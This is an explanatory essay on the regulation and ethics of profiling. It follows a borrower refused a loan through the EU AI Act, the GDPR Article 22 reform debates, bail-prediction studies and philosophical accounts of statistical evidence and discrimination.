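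The legislators justified the delay mainly by the lack of technical standards, which tell companies how to comply. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one of the standards by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The Commission's late guidelines added to the pressure for a delay. More than 110 businesses lobbied for a two-year pause, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*.

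A system already on the market by December 2027 comes under the high-risk duties only if its design later changes significantly. Ana's bank could therefore keep using a scoring program bought in 2026 without coming under those duties, as long as the program's design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The omnibus also shortened the registration form for exempt tools. The Commission had wanted to end registration for these tools, but the legislators kept it, calling it crucial for market surveillance and public accountability.

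### Trivial tools inside the list and serious ones outside it

The rule seems to catch some harmless tools and miss some that can do real damage. Suppose a recruitment tool predicts which applicants prefer a morning interview and suggests times accordingly. It analyses personal preferences, which the GDPR lists in its definition of profiling. If scheduling interviews counts as part of recruitment under Annex III, the tool is high-risk, even though nobody will lose a job because of it. The tool that checks recruiters for inconsistency is a harder case, because it might protect applicants from a biased interviewer, and the extra duties may discourage companies from using it.

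A defender of the rule can answer that providers can often easily avoid profiling. The scheduling tool could ask applicants when they are free, and the consistency checker could assess decisions without rating the people who made them. The rule then pushes companies to drop profiles they do not need. This works less well when the tool's purpose is to profile someone, as when a company wants to know whether a particular recruiter rejects women more often. But that recruiter could lose their job over a false result, so requiring accuracy and human oversight seems reasonable there.

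The tools the rule misses are more troubling. An accounting firm may use AI to meet its legal duty to detect money laundering. The European Commission does not count this system under law enforcement, because the firm acts on its own behalf. The credit-scoring entry also does not cover a business owner whom a lender assesses personally as the backer of a company loan. If Ana had applied through her own company, the bank could have judged her by the same two phone bills without its system counting as high-risk.

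In the omnibus, EU legislators pointed to another gap, which is that systems outside the high-risk category can also be biased. They gave the example of risk-scoring tools for public permits and licences, warning that these can shut certain groups out of public services. They responded by allowing providers and users of such tools to process sensitive data when strictly necessary to find and correct bias, but did not require them to do so.

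These gaps come from the list in Annex III and would remain even if Article 6(3) required case-by-case assessment, because it applies only to systems on that list. Defenders of the list can say that it spares most AI systems a heavy burden, and that the Commission can add uses that meet the Act's criteria without a new law. The GDPR still covers profiling outside the list, and it gives people the right to contest solely automated decisions. That protects Ana if a machine refuses her company's loan because of her personal score, but much less if a loan officer considers the score and makes the decision.

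## The case that profiling is not special

The AI Act's fixed rule can catch a harmless interview scheduler and miss an accounting firm's money-laundering checks. Sceptics of special rules for profiling think the law has chosen the wrong category, so they expect results like these. They argue that people have always judged each other by type, and that uses of data outside the definition of profiling can do as much damage as profiling does.

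### Judging a person always means judging by type

The American legal scholar Frederick Schauer gave the fullest version of this argument in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). People who object to profiles usually want an individual judgment instead. Schauer replied that judgments that look individual also rest on generalisations, which the person judging leaves unstated.

One of his examples is the American rule that made airline pilots retire at 60. Many older pilots could still fly safely, so critics wanted the authorities to test each pilot instead. But a test can't observe how a pilot will fly next year. It measures something like blood pressure, and a high reading counts against the pilot only because other people with high readings have fallen ill. The test may predict better than age does, but using it still means judging the pilot by what happened to others.

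The same applies to Ana if her bank scraps its software and a loan officer interviews her. The officer counts her steady job in her favour because people with steady jobs usually repay, and her frank answers because the officer remembers frank customers who repaid. The officer is generalising from a few hundred half-remembered cases that nobody can check, while the software generalised from 10,000 recorded ones.

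Schauer thought the choice was between better and worse generalisations. He rejected those with no statistical basis, and he accepted that a society may refuse to use a statistically sound one about race, partly because people tend to give race more weight than the evidence supports.

This defeats the claim that an interview would treat Ana as an individual and a score would not. It does less to show that profiling resembles other automated judgments. The police also rely on a generalisation when they trust a speed camera because it has measured other cars correctly. But that generalisation is about the camera, while the one behind Ana's 12% is about people who resemble her.

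### Regulating harm instead of categories

Daniel Solove, a privacy scholar at George Washington University, criticizes the law's categories in *Data Is What Data Does* (2024), mainly the extra protection for sensitive data that the GDPR provides in Article 9 and many newer laws have copied. He argues that the lists of sensitive data are arbitrary. The GDPR's list, for instance, includes trade union membership but not debts or a record of someone's movements.

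He also argues that the lists have no stable boundary. Software can infer sensitive facts from most ordinary data, and if data that permit such an inference also count as sensitive, the category can cover nearly everything. The EU court's ruling on pharmacy orders, which treats an order as health data even if the medicine is for someone else, shows how broad the category can become. Solove would instead regulate how organisations use data, in proportion to the harm or risk of harm. Ana's phone bills are harmless when her phone company files them, useful when a debt adviser reads them, and damaging when a lender rejects her because of them.

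Whether an automated judgment involves profiling does not determine how much harm it does. A shop that guesses a customer's favourite colour is profiling and does almost no damage. A benefits office whose computer misreads a claimant's income may not be profiling anyone, but the mistake can leave a family without money for rent. A law based on harm would give priority to cases like the benefits office.

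A common objection is that harm-based rules come too late, and fail when people do not know that profiling has harmed them. Suppose a recruitment platform predicts that a woman will not be interested in engineering and never shows her the advert for a job she would have got. She does not know about the advert, so she has no reason to complain, and no court will assess her loss.

Solove can answer that his approach covers risk as well as harm that has already happened. Speed limits work this way, since a driver who breaks one pays a fine even if nobody was hurt. But legislators writing a rule about risk have to decide in advance which activities are risky, and they can reasonably include profiling, as the GDPR does when it requires impact assessments. Solove's argument therefore leaves room for special treatment of profiling, but defenders of that treatment have to show that profiling is a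 good enough sign of risk, as speed is on the roads.

Either kind of rule works better if people can find out what an organisation has concluded about them. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the GDPR through the Digital Omnibus. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, argues that this would make it harder for people to find out, because they could request access to their data only for data protection purposes and organisations could tell them less without being asked.

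The limit on access could affect Ana directly. If she requested her file to sue the bank over the refusal, the bank might call her request an abuse of the right. The reduced duty to inform threatens her less, because the Commission's text does not extend the reduction to organisations that make solely automated decisions.

The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), the governments' draft position from June 2026, softened both changes. An organisation could refuse a request as abusive only if it could demonstrate an abusive intention. The reduced duty to inform would apply only to simple relationships that involve little data, such as that between a craftsman and a client, so a company that profiles people on a large scale would still have to inform them.

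### When a formula beats a judge

The sceptics' best evidence comes from studies comparing predictions made by formulas with those made by people, which psychologists have run since the 1950s. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) reviewed 136 such studies, mostly of health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and human experts did substantially better in only a small minority of studies.

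The best-known modern comparison is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018) by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, which uses bail decisions in New York City. Soon after an arrest, a judge decided whether the defendant would wait for trial at home or in jail. New York law required judges to consider only whether the defendant would come back to court. The data covered 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. The researchers trained a program to estimate each defendant's risk of missing court from the current charge, criminal record and age. They set aside 203,338 cases for a final test on defendants the program had never processed.

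Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the program placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear.

The comparison is difficult because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. The researchers addressed this partly by comparing lenient judges with strict ones, who handled similar cases because chance largely determined which judge a defendant got. In an invented example, lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, and 18 of the 90 miss court. Strict judges release 80, and 14 miss court. The program then chooses 10 of the lenient judges' 90 to jail. If 7 of those 10 missed court, 11 of the remaining 80 did, compared with 14 under the strict judges. The program has then done better at the same release rate, and the test uses only outcomes the researchers could observe.

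In a simulation of the whole city, the program cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing failures to appear. The study also found that the program could make such gains while reducing racial disparities in jailing.

These are simulated results, and later studies of tools in actual use have been more mixed. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly decided whether a judge would receive a risk tool's recommendation. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* that the tool did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and that following it without a judge would generally have produced worse decisions. The trial does not refute the earlier study, because the tool was a simple points system, unlike the New York program. But it shows that a program's success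 in one city is a poor reason to trust a different tool in another.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges who overrode a tool's recommendations. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, and most of them chose no better than at random. The other 10% did better than the tool, apparently because they made better use of information it lacked.

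These findings cast doubt on the assumption behind the safeguard in Article 22 of the EU's GDPR, that a person is better off when a human can step in. If Ana's loan officer is like most of those judges, stepping in will make the decision less accurate, and the borrowers he wrongly refuses will be harmed.

Accuracy is only one reason for human review, however. A loan officer who learns that one of Ana's phone bills was paid on time can correct the record, which is different from overruling a sound score on a hunch. The French senators of 1977 also wanted an official to answer for the decision, whether or not he predicted better. The bail studies compare two ways of predicting what people will do, so they give no reason to treat such predictions like measurements of a car's speed. There is also separate evidence that predictions about people often fail.

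### Fair to the people who pay

Insurers also make a moral argument, in addition to the one about accuracy. Under the principle of actuarial fairness, each customer should pay the expected cost of their own risk. A price that ignores risk makes careful customers pay for careless ones. Under the 1988 rate-setting principles of the Casualty Actuarial Society, an American professional body, a rate is not unfairly discriminatory if it is a sound estimate of the future costs of covering the individual risk.

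Ana's lender can make the same argument. Of its 10,000 past borrowers, 1,000 had late bills. Of those, 12% defaulted, compared with 3% of the rest. Suppose that each borrows €10,000 for a year, that a defaulter repays nothing, and that the lender wants only its money back. The interest would then be as follows.

| Borrowers | Interest if the lender prices by late bills | Interest if everyone pays the same |
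|---|---|---|
| 1,000 with late bills | €1,364 | €406 |
| 9,000 others | €309 | €406 |

Charging everyone the same price costs each of the 9,000 others €97, and they can reasonably ask why they should pay it. Pricing by risk could also help Ana, because the bank might offer her an expensive loan instead of none.

A single price may not last either. If one competitor starts to check for late bills, it can offer the 9,000 a better deal. As they leave, the lender's remaining customers become riskier on average and it has to raise its price, which drives away more customers. Economists call this adverse selection.

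Adverse selection is a good reason not to impose a single price on just one company. It is a much weaker argument against a rule that binds all competitors, like the EU's ban on pricing insurance by sex, because customers then have no cheaper competitor to switch to. They can still go without insurance, except where the law requires it, as it does for drivers' liability across the EU.

Another weakness of the moral argument is that the fair price depends on how the company divides its customers. Of the 1,000 borrowers with late bills, 880 repaid everything. If the lender found another feature that separated these 880 from the 120 who defaulted, the €1,364 would turn out to have been unfair to the 880 by the insurers' own standard. No division is final, so "the cost of your own risk" always means the average cost of the group the company currently puts you in.

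Insurers can reply that better data bring the price closer to the individual. A device in the car that records braking and speed lets them charge a careful young man for his own driving instead of the habits of other young men. This weakens the complaint about group averages but strengthens the complaint about intrusion, because a company that judges people more individually usually has to find out more about them. In this case, the insurer now knows where he drives and at what time of night.

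Actuarial fairness also doesn't determine which risks people should bear themselves. In *The Struggle for the Soul of Health Insurance* (1993), the political scientist Deborah Stone contrasted it with solidarity, the idea that the healthy should help pay for the sick. A 2008 American law applies solidarity to genes by forbidding health insurers to base premiums on genetic information, however well it predicts costs. The law does not cover life insurance, so the same trait can be fair to price in one market and not in another.

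### The British reform

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since moved towards the sceptics' position. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. The old rule allowed solely automated decisions in only three situations. The new articles generally allow them if the organisation provides safeguards, but keep a near-ban on decisions that use special category data.

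A British lender may therefore let software refuse Ana without asking for her explicit consent or showing that automation is necessary, because late phone bills are not special category data. The lender must give her information about the decision and let her comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

The reform adopts only part of the sceptics' case. Its rules depend on more than whether a machine made the decision, as Solove would want, but the strictest ones apply to sensitive data, a category he considers unworkable. Profiling also still matters, because Article 22A requires anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful to consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. Parliament evidently thought that a person who approves a profile may contribute less to the decision than it seems.

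Despite the change, in December 2025 the European Commission renewed its finding that British law protects personal data to a standard essentially equivalent to the EU's.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The Commission had published its own, more cautious proposal a month earlier. Article 22 currently gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision unless one of three exceptions applies. The Commission's version would allow such decisions only where one of the same three grounds exists. EDRi objects that this turns a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions.

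The new order of words changes little on its own, because "not unless" and "only where" exclude the same decisions. But courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, and the word "right" makes it easier for Ana to argue that the bank has wronged her personally.

The change to the contract ground matters more, because a bank could rely on it even if its loan officers could make the decision themselves. The test would be whether the bank needs to assess creditworthiness before it lends, and it almost always does. The Commission would require the bank to choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods, but not to compare them with a human assessment. This comes close to the argument from the bail study that if software decides at least as well as people do, their ability to do the job is no reason to forbid the software.

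The first draft that circulated among the governments, in February 2026, seemed to drop the change. The second, two months later, restored part of it. According to the Council of the EU's *Explanatory Note* (2026), the second draft kept the prohibition as a right, with limited exemptions. But under recital 38, in the preamble, a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could also take it.

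A recital cannot override an article, but courts use recitals to interpret unclear articles, and "necessary" is an unclear word. Supporters of a bolder reform also dislike this use of recitals. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, complained that the Council was shortening the statute and lengthening the recitals, giving more power to the regulators whose strict readings had made reform necessary. He was writing about the whole package, but his complaint applies to recital 38.

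The June draft still contained recital 38. It also moved the existing safeguards, including the right to human intervention and the restriction on special category data, into the rewritten article. Governments were due to approve their position at the end of June. They took it off the agenda after Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus* (2026), an update by the Czech industry association AAVIT.

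The governments' ambassadors examined a new compromise on 7 October without adopting it, and agreed on a 179-page text, document 14756/26, on 21 October. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, describes late changes on trade secrets and on a future report about whether the GDPR's duties are proportionate for small companies. Neither change affects automated decisions, so the compromise on Article 22 probably survived, with the old structure in the article and the looser contract test in the recital.

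The European Parliament may resist even that. According to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), the draft report that the two lead committees published in June largely preserves the GDPR's safeguards on automated decisions. Rijo reports that members have since proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the package. Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, although national leaders had asked for a final agreement by the end of 2026.

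If recital 38 becomes law, Ana's bank will have a good argument for letting software refuse her a loan even when its loan officers are free to handle her application. She could still ask one of them to look at her case afterwards.

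## Can facts about other people justify a judgment about this one?

If Schauer is right that all judgment generalises, Ana cannot object to the bank's 12% figure merely because it came from earlier borrowers. But philosophers of law have an example in which nearly everybody objects to a judgment based on a sound statistic. The philosophers' explanations of this objection differ in how much profiling they would rule out.

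### The gatecrashers

Cohen (1977), in *The Probable and the Provable*, imagined a rodeo where 499 people have paid for admission and 1,000 are in the seats. The organisers issued no tickets, and nobody can testify whether a particular spectator paid or climbed over the fence. If the organisers sue a randomly chosen spectator for the entrance fee, the chance that he did not pay is 501 in 1,000. The usual test in a civil case is whether a claim is more likely true than false, so he should lose. Cohen thought our sense of justice revolts against this. The same reasoning would also work against every other spectator, so the organisers could collect 1,000 fees when only 501 are missing.

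Judging a person from facts about a group can seem wrong even when the judgment is very likely to be correct. In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012) describe a stadium where only 10 of 1,000 spectators bought tickets. Any one spectator is 99% likely to be a gatecrasher, yet a judgment against him on that basis still seems wrong. Few people would object to relying on a video that is just as likely to be right. They also compare two cases against a bus company. In one, a witness who is right about 70% of the time says the bus belonged to the company. In the other, nobody identified the bus, but the company owns 70% of the buses in the area. Courts accept the witness's testimony but typically reject the market share as evidence, although the risk of error is the same.

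*Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification* (2021) objects that litigation does not start with a defendant and then look for something he may have done. The objection may weaken the rodeo case as a puzzle about trials, but profiling often starts with the person. A lender scores everyone who applies, and police who screen a crowd start with the people and look for an offence.

The explanations can be tested on three kinds of profiling. A life insurer charges a man of 60 more than a man of 30. Police stop a man because of his ethnicity. A lender refuses a woman a loan because she buys the cheapest engine oil and people who buy it have defaulted more often.

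### Evidence with a causal link

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, gives the example of Mrs Smith, who swerves to avoid a taxi weaving across the road at night and breaks both legs. She did not see the taxi's colour, but Red Cab ran six of every ten cabs in town that night. It is therefore 60% likely that Red Cab caused the accident, yet most people are uneasy about making it pay. Thomson argued that the percentage lacks a causal connection to what the defendant did.

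Thomson listed evidence that would reduce the unease. A witness might say that the cab looked red to him, and its being red would explain why. Red Cab might have held a drunken party for its drivers that evening, which would explain the accident. Or a red cab whose driver seemed drunk might have hit a parked car four blocks further on, and his drunkenness would explain both events. Red Cab's 60% share of the cabs has no such link to the accident, because the share would have been the same if its rival had caused the accident.

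She accepts some statistical evidence. For example, a rejected job applicant may show that the racial make-up of an employer's staff differs widely from that of the local population. An intention to discriminate would explain both that gap and the rejection, so the statistics are relevant to the applicant's case.

On Thomson's account, the causal link matters because without it a correct verdict is a matter of luck. Alfred knows that Bert holds 5 of the 100 tickets in a lottery, so he can be 95% sure that Bert will lose, but he does not know it. If he tells Bert that he knows, and Bert throws the tickets away, Bert can complain even if he would have lost. Alice has better grounds for believing that Bertha will lose, because she has learned that the seller tore up Bertha's ticket stub before the draw. Thomson thought that a jury relying on the percentage is like Alfred, and she sympathised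 with the view that it acts unjustly even when its verdict is true. She accepted that all evidence may ultimately rest on statistics. For example, a jury can use statistics on how often a witness mistakes other colours for red to judge how far to trust that the cab's colour caused his report.

On this account, a speed camera differs from many profiles. The car's speed causes the camera's reading, but the earlier borrowers' defaults have no causal connection with Ana. Her late bills might be weak evidence about her, since a shortage of money could explain both the bills and a later default. The insurer has a stronger case, because ageing contributes to illness and death. The case for using engine oil purchases depends on whether poverty explains both the purchases and the defaults, but scoring software can use the correlation without establishing this. Ethnicity does not cause a man to commit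 a crime, so it gives the police no such evidence about him.

However, the requirement applies most clearly to verdicts. Thomson distinguished saying "I know" from saying only that something is highly probable, which does not invite the listener to rely on it in the same way. An insurer that sets a price by risk makes only the weaker claim. Someone can therefore accept her view of juries and still accept that insurers and lenders may act on probabilities.

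### Beliefs that depend on the facts

Enoch and colleagues rejected Thomson's causal theory of knowledge and used a condition called sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would probably not have held it had it been false. Suppose someone believes their lottery ticket lost because the odds of winning were one in a million. They would have believed the same if it had won. If they had instead checked the numbers in a newspaper, a winning ticket would probably have changed their mind. Most people would say they know the result only after checking the newspaper, even if the overall chance of a mistake is the same in both cases.

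A court that relied on the proportion of gatecrashers would hold a spectator liable even if he had paid. A court with a video probably would not, because the video would show him at the entrance. The speed camera also passes the test, since a slower car would probably have produced a lower reading. If the lender believes that Ana will default, its belief fails the test, because it would have treated her the same way if she were going to repay. But the lender can say it believes only that people with her record default 12% of the time, which would still be true if she repaid.

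The group then argued that sensitivity alone should not matter to the law. They asked readers to choose between two criminal justice systems for their own children, one that convicts only on evidence that meets philosophers' standards for knowledge and one that doesn't require such evidence but convicts fewer innocent people. They thought preferring the first would make a fetish of knowledge.

One argument against using statistical evidence in court is that it weakens the incentive to obey the law. In an invented example, a ticket costs €20 and the penalty for gatecrashing is €100. If courts convict everyone in a crowd made up mostly of gatecrashers, someone who buys a ticket loses €120 and someone who climbs the fence loses €100. If courts require a video, and cameras catch half of the gatecrashers, the buyer loses €20 and the gatecrasher loses €50 on average, so buying a ticket is cheaper.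 The threat of a penalty works only if the verdict would have been different had the person behaved differently, which is much the same condition that a sensitive belief must meet.

This argument is strongest against the police stop, because obeying the law does not protect a man from being stopped for his ethnicity. It barely applies to the insurer, because nobody can choose to stay 30. The lender falls in between. A published rule about late bills rewards people for paying on time, but a secret rule about engine oil gives them no incentive, and a published one would only lead them to buy a different brand.

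Critics have questioned the choice of sensitivity. Michael Pardo argued that courts should care about safety, which roughly means that a belief could not easily have been wrong. In reply, Enoch and Spectre's *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* (2019) doubted the value of safety and repeated that theories of knowledge should have little influence on legal policy. *Statistical Evidence* (2022) likewise holds that reasons unrelated to accuracy do not lead neatly to a rule against finding someone liable on statistics. Profiling is harder to defend with these arguments when it is used to punish, because the incentive argument gives a practical reason for caution that does not depend on any theory of knowledge.

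### A right to be treated as an individual

People who dislike profiles often appeal to a broader right not to be judged by their group, which would also apply to decisions by insurers and lenders. *Differences That Make a Difference* gives the example of a well-qualified young woman who has never considered leaving a job to raise children. An employer may turn her down because it expects women to leave, and she can reply, "Don't judge me by my group!"

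It is hard to say what the right to be treated as an individual requires. *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* (Beeghly 2018) describes a lost child in a grocery shop who sees a stranger in a uniform and expects help. The child judges the stranger by group membership, and nobody would call that wrong, so a right against all such judgments would be absurd.

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen doubted that the usual objection to statistical discrimination could overcome this problem. In "We Are All Different" (2011), he proposed that we treat someone as an individual when we use all the relevant information we can reasonably obtain, statistical or not. By this definition, statistical discrimination can be compatible with treating people as individuals, and we can fail to treat someone as an individual without using group statistics.

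The definition would support Ana if the bank had a record of three loans she had repaid and its software ignored it. But the definition would also give the bank a reason to find out more about her, as insurers do with driving devices. Beeghly adds that the definition does not explain why the duty applies to people and not to objects. Someone who ignores information about a cup in her cupboard fails to treat the cup as an individual, but does nothing wrong.

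In *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, Benjamin Eidelson argues that people are individuals in a morally important sense because they can shape their own lives. He thinks that respecting someone as an individual requires giving reasonable weight to available and relevant evidence of the choices by which they have shaped their life. It also requires predicting their choices in a way that leaves room for them to decide otherwise. One of his examples is an employer who rejects an applicant for an old criminal record despite clear evidence of rehabilitation.

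Neither condition forbids using statistics. Eidelson holds that respect may require us to add facts to a judgment but never to leave out true and relevant ones. He thinks considering race can sometimes help a university treat applicants as individuals, for example when racial bias has distorted their school records. The Supreme Court has often described race-based inferences as demeaning in themselves, which he considers a mistake.

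The insurer therefore does nothing wrong by using age, but it may do wrong if it ignores evidence that a customer has quit smoking. A police officer fails to respect a man if he considers only the man's ethnicity and disregards his behaviour. The lender's use of engine oil purchases is harder for the account to handle. Buying engine oil is a choice, but people seldom express who they are through it, and a lender that gives it great weight while ignoring years of on-time payments has its priorities wrong.

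Beeghly tests both definitions on an imaginary man who rides a bus past a real protest, held by gay customers in 1965 outside Dewey's, a Philadelphia lunch counter whose staff refused to serve people who looked gay. The man thinks the protesters are degenerates. He grew up in a sect that kept other information from him, and he cannot get off the bus to talk to them, so he has used all the information reasonably available to him. He may also believe that the protesters freely choose how they live, so he does not deny their ability to choose. He seems to satisfy both definitions, yet his judgment is plainly wrong. Beeghly concludes that failing to treat people as individuals explains only some wrongful stereotyping, and that this complaint depends on a deeper one, such as disrespect.

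Munch and Knudsen, in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, raise a different problem for Eidelson. Locking someone up for no good reason violates their autonomy, but the prisoner would not naturally complain that the jailer ignored their individuality. They propose instead that we treat people as agents in the right capacity, sometimes as members of a group that acts together. Suppose a scoring program marks a worker as unreliable because she missed five shifts during a strike. The rating is based on her own conduct but misrepresents it, because she was acting with her union. On this view, making a profile more individual does not always make it more respectful.

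### Judgments that demean

In *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), Deborah Hellman argues that it is wrong to distinguish between people in a way that demeans them, which means treating them as less than moral equals. Whether an act demeans someone depends on its meaning in a particular society and on the power of the person who does it. It does not depend on the actor's intentions, on whether the victim feels hurt, or on whether the generalisation behind the act is accurate.

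Age-based life insurance passes her test in most societies, because nearly everyone expects to grow old and a higher price at 60 does not suggest that older people matter less. A police stop that singles out a historically mistreated ethnic minority fails most clearly, even if the officers are polite. The engine oil example would usually pass. A lender that marked people down for buying from halal butchers would probably fail, because the purchase points to a group that already faces contempt.

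People can disagree about what an act expresses. Eidelson's example is a 1991 case in which a prosecutor removed Black jurors from a trial because of their race. Justice Scalia saw no insult, reasoning that every group has its own sympathies. The majority answered that a juror removed for that reason would disagree. Eidelson accepts that social conventions can make an otherwise harmless act disrespectful, but he thinks courts should admit that such conventions are sometimes regrettable and can change.

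Hellman's account is also hard to apply to profiling software. If a program combines 300 features into a score that only another program reads, there is no shared convention about what a low score expresses. She can answer that refusals still have a social meaning when they fall mainly on one group, even if the calculation behind them has none. But the wrong then lies in the pattern of refusals, and the account gives little help to someone like Ana, who is grouped only with other people who pay bills late.

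### The argument over racial profiling

Philosophers disagree most about police stops when they assume, for the sake of argument, that the statistics are correct. In *Racial Profiling* (2004), Mathias Risse and Richard Zeckhauser argued that profiling could be justified in many cases if members of some racial groups commit certain crimes at higher rates and officers carry out stops without abuse. In their view, much of the hurt profiling causes comes from existing racism, so ending the stops would remove only a small part of that hurt.

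In an invented example, a city has 90,000 people in its majority group, 1% of whom carry illegal weapons, and 10,000 in a minority, 2% of whom do. Police can make 5,000 stops. If they choose people at random, they find about 55 weapons, and each member of the minority has a 5% chance of being stopped. If they stop only members of the minority, they find about 100 weapons, and that chance rises to 50%. Police find about 45 more weapons, and the number of innocent people stopped in the minority rises from 490 to 4,900.

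Annabelle Lever replied in *Why Racial Profiling Is Hard to Justify* (2005) that the hurt caused by profiling cannot be separated from the hurt caused by racism. Profiling takes place in a racist society and publicly links a race with crime, so it adds to the racism that Risse and Zeckhauser treat as a separate cause. Her reply is persuasive because an innocent man whom the police stop repeatedly is hurt by the stops themselves as well as by what people already think of him.

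In *Racial Profiling Versus Community* (2006), Lippert-Rasmussen argued that if injustice explains part of the difference in crime rates, and white citizens could help to end that injustice, they are badly placed to offer the difference to Black citizens as a reason for stopping them. This objection can hold even if the stops reduce crime. Risse defended the original argument against both critics in 2007.

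The exchange assumes that police stops do not involve abuse, but in many forces they often do. Still, it shows that accurate figures cannot settle the question. The European Court of Human Rights went further in *Timishev* and accepted no justification.

### How much evidence is enough

Some philosophers accept that statistics are evidence but think a judgment needs more evidence when a mistake would wrong someone. Thomson made the related point that someone who claims to know something must be more certain when the listener has more to lose. Someone who says there is cold chicken in the fridge needs little support, since the listener risks only a wasted trip.

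Decision theory gives the simplest version of the idea. Suppose a lender would lose €10,000 if Ana defaulted and earn €500 if she repaid. Refusing her makes financial sense if her risk of default is above 4.8%, which is 500 divided by 10,500. If a mistaken refusal would also cost Ana €1,000, and the lender ought to count her loss as well as its own, the threshold rises to 13%, or 1,500 divided by 11,500. Her 12% risk then no longer justifies a refusal.

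This calculation changes what the lender should do but not its 12% estimate of the risk. Sarah Moss and Renée Jorgensen Bolinger go further. Like Basu and Schroeder, they hold that moral considerations can affect whether a conclusion about a person is justified. In *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018), Moss argues that we often have a moral duty to keep in mind that someone may be an exception to a statistical rule, and that until we can rule this out, the statistics do not give us knowledge about that person.

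Bolinger, in *The Rational Impermissibility of Accepting (Some) Racial Generalizations* (2020), considers what happens when many people rely on the same generalisation. Suppose most Salvadoran employees at a school are caretakers, and a visitor assumes that a Salvadoran teacher is one too. The mistake is small, but other visitors will make it as well, and it will repeatedly harm the people who do not fit the pattern. An unreliable eyewitness, by contrast, usually makes mistakes about different people. This helps explain why a witness who is right 70% of the time and a 70% market share may deserve different treatment. A threshold based on the harm of a single error cannot explain that difference.

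The main objection is that a claim does not become less likely because believing it would hurt somebody. Critics of Moss and Bolinger can say that this harm should affect only how we act, as in the lender's calculation. The dispute matters little for profiling, since organisations mostly use profiles to act. Bolinger's point about repeated errors holds whichever side is right, and it counts against a lender whose competitors all buy the same score.

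### What each account would restrict

| Account | Life insurer using age | Police stop using ethnicity | Lender using shopping data | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson | Acceptable | No evidence against the man | Weak evidence at best | Findings of guilt or liability without a causal link |
| Enoch and colleagues | Acceptable | Undermines the reason to obey the law | Doubtful if the rule is secret | Uses meant to influence conduct |
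| Lippert-Rasmussen's definition | Acceptable if the insurer uses what else it knows | Wrong if officers ignore other evidence | Wrong if the lender ignores her repayments | Neglect of available evidence |
| Eidelson | Acceptable if the insurer weighs relevant choices | Wrong if officers ignore the man's conduct | Wrong if trivial purchases outweigh her record | Neglect of people's choices |
| Hellman | Acceptable | Wrong | Usually acceptable | Traits and uses that demean |
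| Moss and Bolinger | Acceptable if the insurer claims only a probability | Needs far more evidence | Needs more evidence if errors recur | Uses in which errors wrong people |

None of these accounts implies that all profiling is wrong. Hellman's comes closest to justifying restrictions on which traits may be used, and it supports the extra protection that European law gives to ethnicity and religion. The accounts by Thomson and by Enoch's group best support restrictions on what profiles may be used for. The AI Act's ban on predicting crime solely from a profile fits their concern with punishment, although police act on such predictions before anyone is convicted.

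The accounts also give some support to the distinction between profiling and measurement. A speed camera records something the driver did, and its reading would probably have been different if the driver had behaved differently. A profile often lacks that connection to what the person did, but not always, as Ana's late bills show. The general legal category of profiling is therefore broader than any one of these theories can justify, and it includes many judgments that all of them would allow, such as a life insurer's use of age.

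## Does profiling go wrong in ways other automated judgments do not?

The philosophers who argued about gatecrashers mostly assumed that the statistics were correct. Real profiles contain errors, and supporters of separate rules say these errors are more common than those in other automated judgments, or harder to correct. Speed cameras and accounting programs make mistakes too, so the claim depends on how their errors compare with those in profiles.

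### Why a forecast is hard to contest

Suppose a camera records a car at 68 km/h when it was doing 48. The driver can ask for the photographs and the camera's test certificate, or produce the journey log from his phone, because the car had a real speed and some evidence of it may survive. Ana cannot challenge her 12% risk of default this way. When the bank refuses her a loan, she has neither repaid nor defaulted, so no record can refute the forecast.

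Hideyuki Matsumi and Daniel Solove argue in *The Prediction Society* (2025) that the law should stop treating predictions like any other inference. Forecasts carry old patterns forward because they come from past data, and acting on a forecast can make it come true. Matsumi and Solove also point out that an organisation that acts on a forecast may lose the chance to test it, since a borrower who is refused a loan cannot show that she would have repaid it.

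Ana's case shows how that last problem could arise. After the bank refuses her, she borrows €10,000 from a lender that charges 30% a year instead of 5%. She now owes €3,000 a year in interest rather than €500, and she defaults because she cannot find the extra €2,500. The default on her file seems to confirm the bank's forecast, although the refusal helped to cause it.

Once the lender refuses everyone with late bills, it collects no new evidence about whether such people repay, so its 12% figure could go out of date without anyone noticing.

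The argument covers only forecasts, but profiling also includes judgments about present facts. If a shop wrongly classifies a woman as pregnant, she can prove that she is not. Customs software that assesses containers also makes forecasts, although it profiles nobody and an inspector can open the container to check.

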